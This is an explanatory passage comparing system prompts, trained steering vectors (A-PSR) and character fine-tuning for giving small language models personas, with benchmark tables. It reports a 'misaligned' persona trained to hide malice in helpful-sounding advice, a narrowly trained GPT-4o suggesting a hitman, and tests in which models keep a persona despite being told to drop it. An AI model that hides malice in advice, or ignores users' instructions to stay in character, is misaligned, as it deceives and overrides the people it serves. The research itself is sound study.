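In sycophantic responses from Llama 3.2 3B, prompting shifted the activations strongly at some tokens and almost not at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector shifts them equally at every token. At the layer where a single vector was applied, steering left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, although later layers partly corrected the difference.

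To imitate the uneven push, Heyman and Vandeputte let the model's own activations set the strength at each token:

h ← h + αλ(h)z, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Training adjusts the steering direction z, the vector w and the constant b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. For example, suppose z = (2, 0, 0), w = (0, 1, 0), b = −1 and α = 1. A token with activation (1, 3, 0) has λ = 2, so steering adds (4, 0, 0) to its activation. A token with activation (1, 0.5, 2) has λ = 0, so steering leaves its activation unchanged.

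The version called A-PSR does this at every layer. The same method expressed concepts strongly in Yang and colleagues' broad comparison, but with many side effects. The next table shows trait expression averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Heyman and Vandeputte set the strength of each steering method so that its text was as coherent as prompted text.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
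|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector with varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength, every layer (A-PSR) | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

A-PSR beat the prompt in all three models, though only narrowly in the Llama models. Varying the steering strength by token helped considerably when only one layer was steered. With every layer steered, constant vectors did about as well as varying ones, so most of the improvement over the difference of means came from training the vectors and applying them at every layer. Someone who can't implement the full method might get much of the benefit from trained constant vectors at every layer.

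On the AxBench concepts from layer 20, A-PSR scored 0.87 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.73 for prompting, and 1.12 in the 9B model, compared with 1.08. It scored higher because it expressed the concepts more strongly, but its answers were less relevant. On a scale from 0 to 2, relevance fell from 1.76 with prompting to 1.43 with A-PSR in the 2B model, and from 1.86 to 1.74 in the 9B model.

A simpler result from the same experiment is more useful for understanding why steering did so badly in AxBench. A constant vector trained to imitate the prompt scored 0.90 at layer 20 of the 9B model, compared with 0.32 for the difference of means at the same layer. Both methods add a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the gap in this model was mostly due to how the researchers made the vector. In the 2B model, the same training raised the score only from 0.18 to 0.31.

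Training a vector to imitate a prompt requires a prompt that already works, so this method mostly cannot fulfil Turner and colleagues' hope of producing text that no prompt can. The vector can still exceed the prompt somewhat, because it is trained only on responses in which the prompt succeeded and the user can increase its strength afterwards.

Heyman and Vandeputte also found that steering can reinforce a prompt. They tested instructions about format, such as avoiding commas or answering in JSON, on four models. Adding a trained single-layer vector to the written instruction raised compliance from 72.5% to 89.8% in Phi-3 mini and from 85.7% to 93.1% in Gemma 2 9B. Coherence fell in all four models, by 0.2 to 6 points. Some instructions required a particular number of sections or bullet points, which had to come from the prompt because a single vector for "several sections" can't specify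 it. A hybrid could work the same way for a character, with the prompt giving the details and the vector strengthening their effect on the model.

### Training a new character into the Assistant

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the character appears without a prompt or a vector. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, November 2025) has the fullest comparison with steering. The researchers trained 11 personas into each of three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Lambert was one of the researchers, and the sarcastic answer about steroids in Lambert's textbook comes from this work.

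The personas are all assistants, including a sarcastic one, a remorseful one that apologises too much, a poetic one, and a misaligned one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. Character training therefore replaces the Assistant's personality but keeps its role in the conversation, so the results may not carry over to characters who aren't assistants, such as a janitor or a simulated customer.

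The procedure has three stages:

1. A person writes a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person. One statement for the humorous persona describes gentle teasing and playful banter.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers questions with the constitution in its system prompt, and the small model answers the same questions without it. Training teaches the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
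3. The small model, now partly in character, writes about itself and talks to a copy of itself. Further training on these texts strengthens the character.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let p(y) be the probability that the model in training gives an answer y, and p₀(y) the probability before training. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the main part of the loss that training reduces is

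−log σ(β [log(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻))])

The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability than the rejected one. The training examples don't include the constitution, so the model learns to behave this way without being told to.

For the third stage, each model wrote 10,000 reflections in response to ten requests, including one for a long encyclopedia-style biography. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers added 2,000 ten-turn conversations between two copies of the model. These texts can add details that the constitution leaves out.

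This third stage made the characters more persistent, largely overcoming the tendency of text in the Assistant's voice to pull a model back to the Assistant. To test this, the researchers had the original model answer a question in the Assistant's ordinary voice, then prompted the trained model with "Tell me more" and used a classifier to identify the persona from the continuation. The classifier's F1 score, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after the second stage to 0.95 after the third in Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 in Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 in Gemma.

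Maiya and colleagues also examined which traits the models favoured. They told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and a judge guessed its choice from the answer. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits for each model. The rankings of the three original models had an average correlation of 0.44, which rose to 0.87 after all three were trained to have the loving persona. The training suppressed opposing traits as well as strengthening the ones in the constitution, which suggests that the models learned a fairly complete character.

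### Telling the model to drop its character

Maiya and colleagues tested how well the character produced by each method persisted when the model was told to abandon it. They added one of eight instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only.", to each of 500 ordinary prompts. They then used the classifier to identify the persona from the response, which would usually fail if the model sounded like the ordinary Assistant again.

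Fine-tuned models kept their characters best on average, and the complete fine-tuning procedure did better than its second stage alone. System prompts often failed under these instructions. Steering kept the character much better than system prompts in Llama and Gemma, but did poorly in Qwen.

Steering probably worked in two models because the program adds the same vector at every new token, whatever the user writes. The model may start to comply with the user's instruction, but the vector keeps pushing it towards sarcasm. A system prompt is text in the model's input, so it competes with the user's request. Steering could therefore be better for simulated customers, who should not turn into assistants when messages from the system they are testing tell them to be helpful.

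However, the test rewards a model for staying in character even when users may not want it to. One of the eight instructions asks for the style of "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", and a model that stays sarcastic after that request counts as robust even though it has disobeyed the instruction. The instructions also mean different things to different models. If a model has learned that it is sarcastic, an instruction to answer in the way that feels most like itself would mean staying sarcastic, but a prompted model could reasonably interpret the same instruction as permission to stop.

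The steering in this experiment was also fairly crude. The researchers used vgel's library, which relies on principal component analysis. They built each vector from responses to a single request, "please talk about anything", made with or without the persona's constitution, instead of using a range of questions.

They also tuned the steering strength by hand, settling on 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. They count this as a drawback of steering, which it is when working in raw units, but centroid units are meant to correct the 750-fold difference between Llama and Gemma. With better vectors and a systematic search for the strength, the steered characters might have held up in Qwen too.

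### Coherence and capability after training

On the same 500 prompts, without the orders to drop the character, Maiya and colleagues had GLM 4.5 Air choose the more coherent of two responses, given the intended persona. They kept only verdicts that held when they swapped the order of the responses. The table shows how often character training won.

| Character training against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
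|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Second stage of training only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The steered and trained models differ clearly in one printed example, where a user suggests that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money. The Llama model steered to be sarcastic writes in capital letters and joins dozens of words with hyphens. The trained one compliments the user on a brilliant observation "from the depths of internet research" and then makes a recognisable argument.

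These win rates probably exaggerate the advantage over steering in general, given how the researchers made the vectors. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, may also have favoured text that resembled its own, since it had written the answers that the small models learned to prefer in the second stage.

The prompting figures are another reason for caution. In Llama, character training beat prompting more often than it beat steering, although Bas and Novak found prompted text far more coherent than steered text in the same model. Maiya and colleagues suggest that prompted models, especially Llama and Qwen, exaggerated their personas. If so, the judge was partly choosing the more natural character rather than the more coherent text. Naturalness is useful to measure for fiction, but measuring it makes these scores hard to compare with coherence scores from other studies.

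Training may be best at producing restrained characters. When a user was unhappy with their marriage, the misaligned Llama asked which parts of it felt suffocating. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a GPT-4o model that had become malicious through narrow training recommended hiring a hitman. Maiya and colleagues describe such characters as closer to cartoon villains and regard their own as more convincing, though the comparison is anecdotal.

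Training did little damage to most capabilities. Across three personas and five standard benchmarks, the misaligned persona caused the clearest losses. It lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 67.4% to 53.9%, perhaps because its constitution calls for misleading advice. The loving persona lowered it only to 65.3%, well within the margin of error. But even this benign persona reduced Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 54.7% to 47.4%.

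Steering and fine-tuning can also be combined. The preventative method that Tang and colleagues studied uses a vector to keep a trait out of the weights. A developer could try the reverse and use a vector to train a character in, rewarding the model for responses whose activations lie further towards that character. The finished model would then need no steering. It might learn to produce the right activations without the right behaviour, though, so the developer would still have to check the text and the character's choices.

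### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the three methods as someone would use them today to create a character. Steering results depend heavily on how the researcher makes the vector.

| | System prompt | Steering vector | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Any chat model that accepts a system prompt | The model's activations, which in practice usually means an open model | The weights, or a developer's fine-tuning service |
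| Cost | A little writing, plus extra tokens in each conversation | Contrasting responses and a search for the layer and strength, then very little per reply | Higher at the start (about 14 million tokens of training data per persona for Maiya and colleagues), then nothing extra |
| Strength | High for most targets, but hard to adjust by degrees | Close to prompting on broad traits and sometimes higher; easy to adjust; poor at exact wording | High for a personality; depends on the examples and the amount of training |
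| Knowledge of the character | Good, since the prompt can name the character and supply facts | Poor for biography and expertise | Can be good if the training examples contain the facts |
| Robustness | Users can often talk the model out of the role | Better than a prompt in two of three small models | Best of the three in the same test |
| Coherence | Usually close to normal, though the character may be exaggerated | Falls as strength rises; trained vectors lose less | Usually close to normal |
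| Ease of reversal | Delete the prompt and start a new conversation | Set the strength to zero, and clear the stored activations | Load the original weights, or remove the added ones if they are separate |
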